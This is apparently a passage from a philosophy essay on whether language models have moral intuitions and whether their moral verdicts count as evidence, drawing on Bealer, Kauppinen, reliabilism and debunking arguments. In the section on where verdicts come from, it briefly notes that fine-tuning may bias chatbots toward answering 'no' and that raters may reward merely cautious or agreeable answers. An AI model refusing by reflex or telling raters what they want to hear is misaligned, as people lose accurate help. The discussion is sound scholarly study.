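Affective intuitionism makes feeling a condition for some moral intuitions. If substantive moral intuitions consist of emotions, as Kauppinen holds, a model that feels nothing has none, however good its verdicts are. It might still have formal intuitions, which he thinks require no feeling. Hutton's test for unnoticed emotions relies partly on bodily reactions, such as frowning and sweating, which a language model doesn't have. Researchers could look for an internal state that has some of the effects of indignation,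 such as keeping the model's processing focused on an injustice. But they would have to distinguish it from a representation of somebody else's indignation, which a model needs even to continue a novel about an angry man.

### A model that is always right

A model's moral verdicts might give it no evidence even if they were always correct. Bealer imagines a creature whose guesses come by telepathy from distant beings who work out the truths. He doesn't apply the example to machines, but in a model's case human authors take the place of the distant beings, and training takes the place of telepathy. If the model doesn't understand the verdicts, it seems to have no more reason to accept them than the creature has to accept its guesses.

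Reliabilists think a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can tell that the process is reliable. They can point out that a child who learns from wise parents that cruelty is wrong can't defend her source either, yet we would hardly call her belief unjustified. They can also say that the model, unlike the creature, doesn't need a new message for every question. After training, it has no contact with the authors, yet it can judge quarrels that none of them described. If it judges those correctly too, something inside it probably responds to the features that matter.

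This is a good reply if the quarrels are new. Bealer could answer that the model's reliability is still an accident of its training, since the same program trained on worse books would have been just as fluent but often wrong. The same is true of children, but Bealer ties reliability to a full understanding of concepts, and he would want to know whether the model has that understanding.

A user may have evidence even if the model has none. For Bealer, testimony and other non-basic sources count as evidence for a person if they would be reliable according to the best theory she could build from her own experience and intuitions. To check a moral adviser, she has to rely on her own moral intuitions, at least for the clear cases. An adviser that does well on those may still do badly on disputed ones, as Mogensen's example of two people who disagree only about incest shows.

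### Where the verdicts come from

The discounting rule applies to an intuition if something would have produced it even if it were false. Human text is one of at least three influences on a model that can do this. A model trained only on what slaveholders wrote would probably have approved of slavery. But some human text was written by people who thought carefully and impartially, so a verdict that comes from it still has some value, like the intuition of a landlord who might be judging on the merits.

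Raters' preferences are another influence on a model's answers. Raters may reward an answer because it is right, or because it is high-minded or cautious, or because it agrees with them. Fine-tuning a model as a chatbot seems to bias it toward answering "no", which may be an example of this influence.

A developer's interests may also influence its model's answers. Suppose a company trains its model on millions of books and somebody asks the model whether the company needed the authors' permission. If the model answers no, the company's interest might explain the answer. If the model answers yes, that interest can't explain the answer and is no reason to discount it.

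We can usually only guess how much such influences matter in people, because nobody can raise the same child twice. With a model, developers can save copies during training and compare them. The research institute Ai2 published 37 copies of one of the models that Reblitz-Richardson tested, covering its first 36,000 training steps. The average similarity between the six moral directions rose from 0.06 at the start to 0.34 by step 5,000, then fell slowly to 0.29. Raters' preferences can't explain these changes, because the model was still learning to predict text and hadn't yet been fine-tuned as a chatbot.

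Developers can also retrain a model with something changed, for example by leaving out every text that discusses slavery. They could then describe to the new model how a slave owner treats the people he owns. If it condemned him, its verdict would not simply repeat what people have written about slavery, though it might still depend on what they have written about cruelty. Retraining a large model is extremely expensive, and companies often keep their training data secret, so outside researchers will mostly have to work with small open models.

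Such an experiment can show what a verdict depends on, but not whether that influence makes the model more accurate, because nobody can change the moral truth and run the training again. A developer who thinks that abolitionists' texts improve a model's judgment and slaveholders' texts distort it already has a view about slavery. Berker made the same point about brain research.

### Artificial intuitions

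Some philosophers want to use AI models' responses to thought experiments as evidence. *Philosophical Significance of Artificial Intuitions* argues that this could be worthwhile even if the responses don't predict what people would say. People often misunderstand a case or respond to irrelevant details, and future models might do neither. The paper tests the idea on free will and determinism, the view that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. The models understood the deterministic scenarios better than people did, but framing and the order of questions still strongly affected their answers. The paper concludes that models are not yet a reliable source of intuitions.

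Whether the responses are intuitions at all depends on the account of intuition. The competence account is the least demanding, since it requires only mastery of concepts. If a model has mastered the concept of a vixen, its answer that vixens are female could count as an intuition, whether or not the model is conscious. On Bealer's account, the same answer would count only if it came from a conscious seeming.

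A mathematical comparison by Kilov and colleagues suggests that whether the label matters depends on what the responses are informative about, although an experimental philosopher might say it doesn't matter as long as they are informative. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to sums would also reproduce their mistakes, so we would learn a lot about people from it but little about arithmetic.

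A model's answers may also lack the independence from theory that Huemer values in people's intuitions about cases. The model's training text probably includes many philosophers' arguments about Transplant, so its answer about that case may reflect the theories that a philosopher hoped to test. She would do better to ask about a case that nobody has discussed.
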